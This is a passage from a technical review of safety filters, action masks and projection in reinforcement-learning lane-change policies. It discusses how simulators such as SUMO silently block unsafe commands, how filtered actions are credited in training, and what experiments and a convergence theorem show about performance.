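A program can check one by one whether changing left, keeping the lane and changing right are safe. Steering angle is continuous, so the program must calculate the set of safe angles and restrict the policy's choice to that set.

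For their comparison, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the policy's output to fit the safe range:

$$\tilde a=(a-a_{\min})\,\frac{\tilde a_{\max}-\tilde a_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}+\tilde a_{\min}$$

The full range of actions runs from $a_{\min}$ to $a_{\max}$ and the safe range from $\tilde a_{\min}$ to $\tilde a_{\max}$. The method requires both ranges to have the same centre. If the vehicle can steer between −10 and 10 degrees but only −10 to 2 degrees is safe, the method can use only −2 to 2 degrees, a third of the safe range. If steering straight ahead is unsafe, the method cannot be used at all. With several controls, each safe set must also be a box, which means the safe range of one control cannot depend on the value of another. In practice, the safe steering angle usually depends on speed.

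The safe set can also have a hole, for example when a vehicle approaching an obstacle can pass on either side but not go straight. Projection would then turn two almost identical steering commands, one slightly left and one slightly right, into passes on opposite sides of the obstacle. Rescaling actions to a single range cannot represent both options.

De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen, in *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, impose action bounds that change with the state. This suits a controller whose safe actions form an interval, such as the range of safe accelerations behind another vehicle. Bounds alone do not handle a set of safe actions with a hole in it.

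Discrete actions avoid these difficulties but are less precise. Krasowski and colleagues cite a driving study by Wang (2022) in which an agent with a discrete mask reached the goal less often than one with continuous projection, possibly because the mask worked with only three actions. In adaptive cruise control, however, Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) found that training converged slightly faster with their mask than with projection.

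### Which action gets the credit

When a filter changes an action, the learning algorithm needs a rule for which action to associate with the outcome. Suppose the policy chooses a left lane change, the filter makes the vehicle keep its lane, and the vehicle receives a reward of 0.8. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record the step, which they call learning tuples. The table applies them to this example, with a penalty of 1 for an unsafe choice. In all four, the next state is the one the vehicle actually reached.

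| Learning tuple | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Left | 0.8 |
| Adaptation penalty | Left | −0.2 |
| Safe action | Keep lane | 0.8 |
| Both | Left, and keep lane as a separate record | −0.2 for left, 0.8 for keep lane |

The naive tuple credits the left lane change with the result of keeping the lane. Without the adaptation penalty, training does not discourage the policy from choosing unsafe actions, so the policy can come to depend on the filter.

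The safe-action tuple records what actually happened, which suits DQN because it can learn from actions it didn't choose. However, the network gets no data about the blocked lane change, and an inflated Q-value for that action can again corrupt the targets unless the program masks the action when computing them.

This tuple causes a different problem for PPO, which assumes that the recorded actions follow the policy's probabilities. The next table shows how far the executed actions can depart from those probabilities when they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the filter blocks the left lane change.

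| Method | Left | Keep lane | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without a filter | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Mask | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Replacement with keeping the lane | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With a discrete mask, the agent always executes the action it chose, so the naive and safe-action tuples are identical. PPO can account for the mask by using the masked probabilities. With replacement, the naive tuple records the policy's original action, which keeps the data consistent with the policy's choices but makes safe and unsafe actions harder to distinguish.

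The Ford algorithm records actions in a similar way to the "both" tuple. It stores the substitute action with its real outcome and the unsafe action with a collision reward, but unlike the tuple in the table, it stores no next state for the unsafe action. If a harmless lane change is wrongly flagged as unsafe, the network therefore learns that it ends in a crash.

### A benchmark on a pendulum and a quadrotor

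Krasowski and colleagues compared all three methods on two control tasks, neither of which involved driving. In one, the agent balanced an inverted pendulum. In the other, it held a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. The researchers used the same set of safe states for every method and trained five algorithms, including DQN and two versions of PPO, with ten random seeds each.

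As the theory predicts, none of the three methods violated the safety conditions, while the unprotected policies still violated them after converging. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than projection or masking. Training with a filter converged about as fast as training without one, or faster, and earned more reward at the start.

The adaptation penalty gave the best results with both replacement and projection, even though it was a simple constant. It also led to the fewest interventions and a higher average reward than the unprotected policies. The naive tuple did much worse with projection than with replacement. Recording the safe action helped projection but harmed replacement, particularly with PPO. A likely reason is that replacement changes actions more, so the policy itself would seldom have chosen the recorded action.

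The ranking may not apply to lane changes. Masking did well with discrete actions, which most lane-change policies use, but its average also includes the restrictive rescaling method for continuous actions. The tasks had no other road users, and the researchers could calculate the safe states in advance. On a highway, replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one might cause an unnecessary lane change, so keeping the lane may be a better substitute when it is safe.

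The reported intervention rates are not fully comparable across methods. For replacement and projection, the rate is the share of steps in which the filter changed the action. For masking, it is based on the size of the set of safe actions, and that set can shrink without changing the action the policy would have chosen.

### Masks in driving since 2024

Masks can also speed up learning. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) used one to prevent jerky steering. Its PPO policy followed routes in CARLA and chose among 11 steering positions and two throttle settings. The mask allowed only steering positions within two steps of the current one, which left at most 10 of the 22 combinations. The mask did not check for collisions.

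They compared the mask with a permanent reduction to five steering positions and with relative steering, in which the policy chooses how much to change the current position. The table shows how many steps each version needed to reach 60 percent of the best reward that any version achieved. The last column totals the results of five drives on each of 11 routes.

| Steering | Training steps to target | Completed test drives |
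|---|---|---|
| Relative, range −0.5 to 0.5 | 1.02 million | 43 of 55 |
| Five fixed positions | 1.41 million | 35 of 55 |
| Relative, range −1 to 1 | 1.66 million | 20 of 55 |
| All 11 positions | 1.88 million | 35 of 55 |
| All 11 positions with mask | 2.75 million | 35 of 55 |

The mask slowed learning by 46 percent compared with the full set of actions, so a smaller choice of actions does not guarantee faster learning. The mask did not increase the number of completed drives either, but it made driving steadier on most types of route. On straight routes, for example, the average distance from the lane centre was 0.12, compared with 0.28 without the mask. Each route was driven five times, but the policy always took its most probable action, so most routes probably had the same outcome every time and the repeated drives added little information.

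Delavari and colleagues kept all 22 actions in the network's output and masked some of them, instead of renumbering the available ones. With renumbering, the same output could mean a left turn in one state and a right turn in another, which they expected to hinder learning. With relative steering, the same output also leads to different wheel positions in different states, but it has a consistent meaning, such as "a little further left". Over the narrower range, the agent learned fastest with relative steering.

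Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Imitation to Exploration*, apply what they call an action mask to continuous driving. The mask uses laser-scanner data to clip the planned path so that it avoids obstacles. Because this happens after the policy has chosen the path, the mask works more like a projection. It treats all obstacles as static, so the policy must learn to deal with moving vehicles. On a CARLA benchmark, the system hit fixed objects 0.02 times per kilometre and other vehicles 0.37 times. This difference is consistent with the mask ignoring obstacles' motion, but two other systems in the comparison hit fixed objects even less often, and the researchers did not test their system without the mask.

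In the 2026 experiments by Yan and colleagues, the Q-order check selects the same lane-change action as a mask applied during action selection. The check prevented nearly all collisions in normal traffic, but not in adversarial traffic.

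## Safety checks inside the traffic simulator

Some traffic simulators check the commands they receive, which may protect a policy during training even if it has no mask or other safety filter. If the policy requests a lane change into a gap that is too small, the simulator may keep the vehicle in its lane without reporting this to the learning program. The check is often on by default, so researchers may not know about it and may credit the policy with safety that is partly due to the simulator.

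### Lane-change and speed modes in SUMO

SUMO uses its own driver models to move every vehicle. A learning program controls the ego vehicle through the TraCI interface, and SUMO's *Change Vehicle State* describes what happens when a command conflicts with those models. Each vehicle has a lane-change mode, a number whose binary digits switch individual rules on or off.

| Lane-change mode | Lane changes without a request | Check on a requested lane change |
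|---|---|---|
| 1621 (default) | Yes, unless they conflict with a request | Gaps must allow for speed and braking |
| 512 | No | Gaps must allow for speed and braking |
| 256 | No | Avoids immediate collisions only |
| 0 | No | None |

In its default mode, SUMO treats a lane-change request from the policy as urgent. It adjusts the speeds of the ego vehicle and the surrounding traffic to make the change possible, but carries it out only when the gaps are sufficient. It also allows lane changes that the policy never requested, for example to overtake or to return to the right. Some of the overtaking in a test may therefore come from SUMO's own lane-change model.

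Each lane-change request has a duration, and SUMO keeps trying to carry it out until that time runs out. Suppose the policy decides once a second, but each request lasts five seconds. If a gap opens after three seconds, the vehicle changes lanes even though the policy may have since chosen to stay. The learning algorithm then credits the lane change to the wrong decision.

A separate speed mode governs acceleration and braking. The default, 31, limits the ego vehicle to a speed that SUMO's car-following model considers safe, and also enforces its acceleration and braking limits, right of way and red lights. If the policy accelerates towards a slower car, SUMO restricts its speed to prevent a collision. Mode 96 turns off all these checks, including the acceleration and braking limits. Mode 30 turns off only the safe-speed check, which makes it more suitable for testing whether a policy can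 keep a safe speed without SUMO's help.

Changing one mode does not affect the checks in the other. With lane-change mode 0 and speed mode 31, the ego vehicle can cut in dangerously, but SUMO still brakes it behind the car ahead. According to SUMO's *Safety* page, users who want to cause collisions with TraCI commands have to disable the checks in both modes.

### What SUMO counts as a collision

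By default, SUMO registers a collision when the gap between two vehicles falls below the follower's minimum gap, normally 2.5 metres, even if the vehicles do not touch. Setting the option `--collision.mingap-factor` to 0 restricts the count to physical collisions. Two studies that set this option differently can therefore report different collision rates for identical driving.

By default, the simulator responds to a collision by "teleporting" the following vehicle to the next section of its route. If the ego vehicle cuts in and the car behind hits it, the simulator moves that car away and the ego vehicle drives on. A training program that checks only whether the ego vehicle is still on the road would miss the collision. If the ego vehicle is the follower, the teleport moves it forward, so a reward based on position could increase because of the crash. The simulator can also be set to remove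 both vehicles, issue a warning or do nothing.

### highway-env and CARLA

highway-env is a small highway simulator written in Python and maintained by the Farama Foundation. Its standard actions are lane left, lane right, faster, slower and idle. The Farama Foundation's *Actions* explains that an unavailable action has the same effect as idle. But the test for availability, which appears in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.action*, considers only whether a reachable lane exists on that side and whether the vehicle has reached its highest or lowest target speed. It ignores other vehicles.

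The simulator lets the policy steer into an occupied lane and crash. The Farama Foundation's *Highway* gives a default reward of −1 for a collision, and the foundation's code then ends the episode. The Farama Foundation's *Behavior* describes the surrounding vehicles as using the IDM and MOBIL, but MOBIL's braking limit restricts only those vehicles' lane changes, not the policy's. The simulator does refuse commands to leave the road, so a policy in the rightmost lane can choose "lane right" at every step without changing lanes. Counting its actions would therefore overstate its lane changes.

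In CARLA, the policy or its controller sets the throttle, brake and steering, and a physics engine calculates the motion. If the vehicle steers into its neighbour, they collide, and a collision sensor can report the contact. Only software that the researchers add can block the lane change. CARLA also has a traffic manager that drives vehicles automatically, and its command to force a lane change disregards possible collisions.

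### One refused lane change in training

Suppose the ego vehicle is stuck behind a truck and earns 0.8 per second, so staying in the lane is worth 80 at $\gamma=0.99$. The policy requests a left lane change, the gap is too small, and SUMO keeps the vehicle in its lane. The next reward is 0.8, and the next state is the one that staying would have produced. The program nevertheless stores both under "left", as in the naive learning tuple. DQN then moves the Q-value of "left" towards

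$$0.8+0.99\times 80=80$$

This is exactly the value of staying, so the network learns that steering towards an occupied space is harmless.

If the left lane is faster and worth 82, the best policy is to request it at every step, because refused requests carry no penalty and SUMO changes lanes as soon as it finds a sufficient gap. The policy therefore never has to learn which gaps are safe. Without SUMO's gap check, the same policy would steer the car into the first vehicle alongside it.

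A penalty of 1 for each refused request lowers the target for "left" to 79, which encourages the policy to wait for a better gap. But the policy learns the simulator's threshold and still has no experience of collisions. If its inputs do not show why requests fail, it may stop making them. With a gain of 2 and a penalty of 1, a request has a positive expected value only if its chance of success is above one third.

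The reward has to penalise lane-change requests as well as completed manoeuvres, because a penalty that applies only when the lane number changes would not discourage refused requests. In the study by Hoel and colleagues, the truck received a penalty of 1 for every lane-change action, which would discourage refused requests too.

A program can call `couldChangeLane`, a function listed in SUMO's *traci.vehicle*, to check whether a lane change is possible. SUMO also records why a vehicle cannot change lanes. For example, the state "overlapping" means a conflict with a neighbouring vehicle or its minimum gap, according to *Lane change state*, a reply on SUMO's mailing list. The program can use this information to store the action that the vehicle actually carried out, or to mask the request beforehand.

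### From 267 requests per episode to about 20

Ye, Zhang and Sun (2018), in *Automated Vehicle's behavior decision making using deep reinforcement learning*, counted refused lane-change requests throughout training. They used VISSIM, a commercial traffic simulator, with a three-lane road and 700 vehicles per hour in each lane. An actor-critic policy set the acceleration and chose whether to move left, move right or stay in the lane. If the gap was too small for a requested lane change, the vehicle stayed in its lane and received a reward of −0.8.

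The last column of the table multiplies the number of requests by the success rate.

| Training episodes | Requests per episode | Success rate | Completed lane changes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 267 | 3.2% | 8.5 |
| 500–1,000 | 127 | 7.5% | 9.5 |
| 1,000–2,000 | 51 | 8.0% | 4.1 |
| 2,000–3,000 | 51 | 3.5% | 1.8 |
| 5,000–6,000 | 22 | 4.7% | 1.0 |
| 10,000–11,000 | 16 | 4.3% | 0.7 |

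At first the policy chose almost at random, so two thirds of its decisions were lane changes. Lane-change requests later settled at about 20 per episode, and the researchers conclude that the vehicle learned not to change lanes at the wrong moment. The success rate only partly supports this conclusion, because it rose to 8 percent and then fell back to about 4 percent, with the simulation still refusing about 24 of every 25 requests. The policy had learned to make fewer requests but was hardly better at choosing gaps than at the start.

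Judging by the rewards, even 16 requests seem to have been too many. At the average speed of 12.7 m/s, ordinary driving earned about 0.57 per step. A refused request earned 1.37 less than that, while a completed lane change late in training earned 6.5 on average, or about 5.9 more. Counting only these immediate rewards, about 19 percent of requests had to succeed to match ordinary driving. The remaining requests may have come largely from exploration, which continued during training.

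The average reward for completed lane changes rose from 2.3 to 6.5. Headways averaged 4.7 seconds to the vehicle ahead and 4.8 seconds to the one behind, compared with averages of 1.5 to 3.1 seconds in recordings from two US highways. But the safety check had already refused lane changes into the smallest gaps, so these figures reflect the policy and the check together. The researchers also saw the vehicle stay behind a slower one when they expected it to overtake.

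The paper doesn't specify when a gap is too small. VISSIM has its own limits, and PTV Group's *Applications and driving behavior parameters of lane changing* lists adjustable settings that include the maximum acceptable braking for the vehicle changing lanes and for the vehicle behind it in the new lane. A different setting could change the success rate even if the policy stayed the same.

### Whose safety record is it?

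In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) disabled all of SUMO's safety mechanisms for the ego vehicle and left them enabled for the other vehicles. They also prevented the other vehicles from changing lanes to follow a route or to make room. Their double DQN chose among two lane changes, four rates of acceleration or braking, and keeping the current speed.

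The policy drove 100 times for 60 seconds in each of four conditions, which varied the speed of slow vehicles and the precision of the other drivers. It collided in 2 to 4 percent of drives in each condition, with 11 collisions in all 400 drives. There were no collisions when SUMO drove the same vehicle with its default settings. The policy drove faster than SUMO (20.0 m/s compared with 18.4 m/s when slow vehicles were slowest and drivers were precise) and changed lanes about six times as often.

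The same policy might have had no collisions with the simulator's default safety checks on, so the 11 collisions recorded without them better show how often its own decisions failed. Makantasis and colleagues considered this rate prohibitive for real roads and proposed a separate mechanism to carry out the policy's actions safely. Their follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, added rules based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

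Many papers don't report the simulator's safety-check settings. *SECRM-2D* (Shi, Smirnov and colleagues, 2024) used the 2020 PPO method of Ye and colleagues as a baseline in SUMO. The baseline crashed in 3 percent of normal drives and 21 percent of drives with emergency braking, compared with 0.5 percent in the original SUMO tests. The later study's traffic may have been harder, or its version of the method may have lacked the module that replaced dangerous actions. SUMO's checks may also have differed, but neither paper reports the lane-change or speed mode, which control those checks.

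Shi and colleagues' own controller had no crashes in any test. It limited acceleration and prohibited lane changes that would leave less than a safe distance from the new leader or follower. The paper gives the formulas, so the result is for a policy with known constraints. The baseline's crashes suggest that at least some of SUMO's checks were off, but without knowing the modes, readers cannot rule out that the simulator contributed to the controller's crash-free result.

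### Traffic that always brakes

Even with every check on the ego vehicle disabled, the surrounding vehicles can prevent its mistakes from becoming collisions. SUMO's vehicles respond to traffic as it was in the previous simulation step, so with steps of 0.1 seconds they react within about 0.1 seconds unless the researchers set a longer interval between decisions. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 1 metre before such a vehicle starts braking, compared with 10 metres for a driver who takes a full second to react.

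The simulator built by Alizadeh and colleagues let surrounding cars brake at up to 20 m/s², well above the 11.5 m/s² that Krasowski and colleagues assumed as a car's maximum. Suppose the ego vehicle cuts in at 15 m/s in front of a car travelling at 26 m/s. If that car brakes at 20 m/s² without delay, it needs a gap of only 3 metres to slow to the ego vehicle's speed without hitting it. If it reacts after one second and brakes at 8 m/s², it needs about 19 metres. A cut-in that leaves a 5-metre gap would therefore cause no collision in the simulator but a serious one on a road.

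The ego vehicle's mistakes can show up in its effect on other vehicles. In their intersection study, Isele and colleagues counted the time steps in which other vehicles braked and recorded the ego vehicle's closest distance to any of them in each trial. They attributed all braking by other vehicles to the ego vehicle, which is too strict for a busy highway, where vehicles also brake for each other. A better measure there would be how much the new follower brakes in the seconds after a lane change.

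### What a paper should report

A reader needs the following information to interpret a collision rate:

| Information | Reason |
|---|---|
| Simulator version, with lane-change and speed modes in training and testing | Shows which unsafe commands could take effect |
| Definition of a collision and the simulator's response to it | The count may include near misses or omit vehicles that hit the ego vehicle |
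| Lane changes requested, completed, refused and made without a request | Separates the policy's decisions from the simulator's |
| Driver model, reaction time and maximum braking of other vehicles | Shows how much the traffic compensates for mistakes |
| Smallest gaps and hardest braking by new followers | Reveals dangerous lane changes that did not end in a collision |
| Number and length of test drives, with all collisions | No collisions in 100 drives is still compatible with a true rate of 3 percent |

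The simulator version matters because driver models change. Version 1.27.0 of SUMO, released in May 2026, fixed an error that let vehicles enter a slower lane too fast. Most of the other information takes little extra work to collect. SUMO can record the actual gaps at every lane change and the gaps that safe braking would have required, along with times to collision and braking rates.

The most direct way to test whether the simulator's checks are preventing collisions is to run the trained policy twice in the same traffic, once with the checks and once without. If collisions rise from 0 to 5 percent without them, the checks were preventing those collisions. The second run should keep the physical limits on acceleration and braking, since a vehicle that can stop instantly would also distort the results.

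### Why leave the checks on

Built-in checks help training by preventing many of the collisions and resets that made learning less stable in *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning*. When the simulator blocks a lane change, the drive continues, so the policy is also trained on the later stages. In the 2018 study, the simulator blocked about 258 requests per episode at the start of training. If it had carried them out, most episodes would probably have ended within seconds.

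Refused lane changes are much more common than collisions, so penalizing them gives the policy frequent feedback about small gaps. The check adds almost no computation because the simulator already calculates gaps and speeds to move its own vehicles, whereas set-based prediction can slow training considerably. The simulator's check could first reject obviously unsafe requests, and a slower test could then examine the rest.

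A real vehicle does not have the simulator's built-in check that blocks unsafe commands. If the policy relies on that check, the designers have to build an equivalent one into the vehicle and test the policy and the check together, using estimated positions and speeds instead of the exact values the simulator supplies.

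## What safety filters do to convergence and performance

A safety filter changes both the actions the vehicle carries out and the experience the policy learns from. It can therefore speed up training, slow it down, or produce a policy that cannot drive without the filter. In a lane-change experiment published in 2020, Krasowski and colleagues measured these effects by training policies with and without a mask, then testing each policy under the other condition.

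### Driving in place of a recorded car

The experiment used highD, a dataset of drone recordings from six locations on German highways. The researchers divided 5.1 hours of traffic into scenarios of about 12.5 seconds. In each one, they replaced one vehicle with the ego vehicle and made the replaced vehicle's final position the goal. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and did not react. The researchers trained on 80 percent of the scenarios and tested on the rest.

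The policy chose between moving left, moving right and continuing in its lane. Its 16 inputs described six neighbours within 150 metres, the ego vehicle's own speed and acceleration, and the position of the goal. Reaching the goal earned 100 points and a collision cost 100. There were smaller rewards for progress and for driving in the goal's lane, and a penalty whenever a gap $d$ was shorter than the safe distance:

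$$-10\left(\frac{d_{\text{safe}}}{d}-1\right)$$

At half the safe distance the penalty is 10 points per step, and at a tenth of it 90 points.

In a preliminary comparison without the mask, PPO reached the goal in 93.5 percent of test scenarios and DQN in 89.7 percent, so the researchers continued with PPO. They trained four PPO agents, two with the mask and two without. In each pair, one agent used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a fully connected network that uses only the current inputs, and the other used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information over from earlier steps. The mask used set-based prediction, and a fail-safe controller took over when the mask ruled out every action.

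The masked agents converged within 1 million steps, while the unmasked agents needed 3 million. At the start of training, the unmasked agents changed lanes about five times per scenario and the masked ones about once. The rate later settled at about 0.2, compared with 0.1 for the recorded drivers.

The distance penalty in the reward probably explains part of the speed-up. The unmasked agents often drove so close to other vehicles that this penalty dominated their returns. The masked agents never violated the safe distance, so they never incurred the penalty, which was the largest and most variable term in the reward. With only a fixed collision penalty, the difference in learning speed might have been smaller.

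### What happened when the mask was swapped

The table gives the test results for every combination. It leaves out collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause.

| Network | Mask in training | Mask in testing | Collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | No | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| MLP | No | No | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| LSTM | Yes | Yes | 0% | 87.5% |
| MLP | Yes | Yes | 0% | 75.4% |
| LSTM | Yes | No | 23% | 25% lower than with unmasked training |
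| MLP | Yes | No | 27% | 62% lower than with unmasked training |
| Both | No | Yes | 0% | About 87% |

Agents trained with the mask collided in about a quarter of scenarios when run without it. Krasowski and colleagues explain that these agents had never experienced dangerous situations or the penalties for them. Because the vehicle never took a masked action during training, the policy did not learn to avoid such actions.

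The agents trained without the mask reached their goals 8 to 10 percentage points less often when it was added for testing. All the agents had almost the same mean speeds as the recorded drivers, so slow driving does not explain the drop. Some goals may have been unreachable with the mask, because the recorded drivers sometimes violated the safe distance and a removed vehicle's final position could therefore lie in a gap that the mask blocked the ego vehicle from entering.

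The MLP agent lost another 12 points when trained with the mask, while the LSTM agent lost none. The researchers suggest that the LSTM's memory helped, for example by capturing how neighbouring vehicles were accelerating. With only one agent of each kind, the gap could also be due to chance.

The way the study combined PPO with the mask may also have contributed. The researchers argue that masking leaves PPO's ratio of new to old probability unchanged, but this holds only if the total probability of the safe actions stays the same. Suppose an update changes the probabilities of left, keep and right from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the mask blocks left. The ratio for keeping the lane is 1 without the mask but 0.83 with it, because the masked probability falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

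### A third of the steps, 16 times the computation

With the mask, each training step took 5.46 seconds, about 49 times as long as without it. The masked agents needed a third as many steps, but their training still took about 16 times as long overall. If the steps ran one after another, 1 million masked steps would take 63 days and 3 million unmasked steps about 4 days.

To break even, a masked step could take at most three times as long as an unmasked one, or 0.34 seconds, so the safety test would have to become about 24 times faster. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the implementation needs optimizing before the faster convergence helps.

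Agents given this mask only at deployment were as safe as agents trained with it, reached at least as many goals, and took far fewer resources to train. The experiment therefore gives little reason to train with the mask in a simulator, where collisions harm nobody. The case for masked training is much stronger on a real road, where the unmasked agents' collisions would be unacceptable.

### The theorem: a perfect filter costs nothing in the long run

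*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter does not reduce performance, so the lost goals are not an inevitable result of filtering.

Their proof starts from the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the vehicle safe forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is also in that set. A perfect filter $\phi$ replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged:

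$$\phi(s,a)\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for all } a,\qquad \phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ if } a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment. The policy can propose anything, and the filtered environment responds to the action that the filter lets through. The theorem makes three claims about this environment:

- The vehicle stays safe throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm proposes.
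- An algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges in the filtered one.
- A policy that is optimal in the filtered environment performs as well as the best safe policy, provided that it keeps the same filter in use.

The third claim depends on the following equality, in which $V(s')$ is the value of the next state:

$$\max_{a}\Bigl\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')\mid s,\phi(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr\}=\max_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Bigl\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')\mid s,a\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

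The left side is the best result when the policy may propose any action and the filter corrects it, and the right side is the best result among safe actions. They are equal because the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. For example, if keeping the lane is worth 80, moving right is worth 78, and moving left is unsafe, a filter that turns "left" into "keep" makes the three proposals worth 80, 80 and 78. The maximum is 80, which is also the value of the best safe action. Repeating the calculation for every state leads both problems to the same optimal values, since each repetition shrinks any remaining difference by the factor $\gamma$.

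The example also shows how the theorem can hold despite the crashes in the swapped experiment. "Left" and "keep" are tied at 80, so a policy that always proposes "left" is optimal with the filter but steers into the neighbouring car without it.

The theorem assumes that every drive starts in a safe state, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. The algorithm must also meet its usual conditions for convergence, such as exploring enough and reducing its learning rate suitably. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence.

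Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated robot car that had to reach a goal among fixed pillars or circle quickly inside a walled square. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if this brought the car to a known safe state, such as standing still. Over five random seeds, it had no safety violations in either task. The other filter used a network's estimate of safety and had some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained without one. The simulation-based filter also sped up learning considerably on the circling task.

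These policies trained for 100,000 to 150,000 steps, but the fallback policy and safety estimates first needed 2 million steps in a simulator. A safe fallback was also easy to define in these tasks because the obstacles were fixed pillars and walls, which cannot hit a stationary car. Stopping is less safe on a highway, where another vehicle can hit the car from behind.

### Where lane changing breaks the assumptions

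**Conservative tests.** The theorem requires a filter that never blocks a safe action, but practical safety tests reject many lane changes that would end safely. Suppose the ego vehicle receives a reward of 0.8 per second behind a truck and would receive 1 per second in the next lane. With $\gamma=0.99$ and no lane-change penalty, changing lanes at once gives a return of 100. The return falls to about 95 if the filter delays the change by 30 seconds, and to 80 if the filter never permits it. More training cannot recover this loss, although a policy trained with the filter may learn to find gaps that the filter accepts.

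**Imperfect models.** The theorem requires a set of permanently safe states. On a busy highway, hardly any state qualifies unless the filter assumes limits on other drivers' behaviour, and those limits rarely match real drivers exactly. Wang and Althoff's program sometimes found no safe plan at the beginning of a recorded scenario, so the safe start is not guaranteed either.

**A changing environment.** Other vehicles that learn at the same time make the environment non-stationary, with or without a filter. The filter itself can also change. Brorholt and colleagues recalculate their probabilistic shield during training, so it may later allow an action it once blocked. Wang and Althoff's filter falls back on the last plan that passed, so its output depends on that plan as well as on the current traffic. The theorem would apply only if the state included the plan.

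*FAITH* (2026) presents a method that learns the filter alongside the policy. The method holds the filter fixed during each policy update, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. It also keeps earlier unsafe and nearly unsafe experiences in the replay memory so that the filter doesn't forget them as the policy becomes safer.

The proof shows that a safety filter preserves any convergence guarantee an algorithm already has, but DQN and PPO with neural networks have no general guarantee. Real training runs also stop after a limited number of steps, so the filter's effect on learning speed still matters.

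In the 2020 experiment, even agents trained without the mask reached only about 87 percent of goals once it was in place. This suggests that the lost performance came more from the strictness of the safety test than from any harm the mask did to learning.

### Chattering between policy and filter

A policy that doesn't account for the filter may keep proposing actions that the filter blocks, causing a back-and-forth called chattering. Suppose the policy accelerates at 2 m/s² whenever it can, and the filter brakes at 2 m/s² instead whenever the gap is too short. Near the minimum gap, the vehicle may alternate between accelerating and braking every second. It keeps roughly the same average speed as a vehicle that drives steadily, but it jerks its passengers back and forth.

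Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measure chattering by how quickly the control inputs change. For inputs $u_k$ at intervals of $\delta t$, the measure is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{k}\left\lVert\frac{u_k-u_{k-1}}{\delta t}\right\rVert^2}$$

Steady acceleration scores 0. A minute of alternating between 2 and −2 m/s² at one decision per second scores about 31.

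One experiment used PPO to train a policy to fly a simulated drone along a figure of eight. With a filter added only after training, the drone scored 16.4. Training with the filter and a penalty for being corrected lowered the score to between 3.0 and 9.4, depending on the size of the penalty. However, a policy trained without the filter but with a large penalty for violating the limits scored 3.2, so most of the reduction was possible without running the filter during training.

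Chattering can also happen sideways during lane changes. The policy starts a lane change, the gap shrinks, the filter steers the vehicle back, and the policy starts the change again. Requiring the vehicle to complete each lane change, as Krasowski and colleagues did, prevents this oscillation. The safety test must then cover the whole manoeuvre, since the vehicle can no longer abort it.

A filter can also leave the vehicle stuck. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that filters of this type can make a stable controller oscillate or settle in the wrong place. For linear systems, they reduced the problem by optimizing the controller and the filter together. A similar problem can occur on a highway when a vehicle is beside a slower car in the target lane. The filter blocks the lane change, although slowing down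 briefly would open a gap. A filter that makes the smallest correction at each step won't slow the vehicle to open that gap, but a policy that trains with the filter can learn to do so.

### Does a filter speed up learning?

Several driving studies report faster learning with a filter, and the Ford policy learned nothing usable without its check. *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (2025) trained connected automated vehicles (CAVs) together. In light traffic, the shielded vehicles reached high rewards after 13,200 episodes and the unshielded ones after 19,800. At another traffic level, the shielded vehicles reached their best policy after 16,200 episodes, compared with 18,400 without shields. The shielded vehicles' results also varied less.

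In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a policy planned the path of a drifting car and a safety filter corrected it. At first, the filter corrected the path heavily, but the car still strayed too far and episodes ended early. Later in training, the policy proposed smoother paths, the filter intervened less, and episodes lasted longer.

But a filter can also slow learning. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), shielded PPO stayed safe but converged slightly more slowly than plain PPO in most test environments, none of which involved driving. In two bridge-crossing tasks, shielded PPO was much slower, while plain PPO converged immediately. The safety constraint was very restrictive in those tasks, so plain PPO could probably take a shortcut that the shield blocked. If so, plain PPO was solving an easier problem,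 and its solution was not acceptable.

*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* makes the most ambitious claim for merging, that its analysis proves shielding improves both safety and learning efficiency. Its policy chooses one of five actions: two lane changes, accelerating, slowing down or keeping its speed. A model predictive controller, which plans motion by simulating several steps ahead, predicts where the chosen action would take the vehicle. If it predicts a conflict with another vehicle, the shield makes the vehicle slow down instead.

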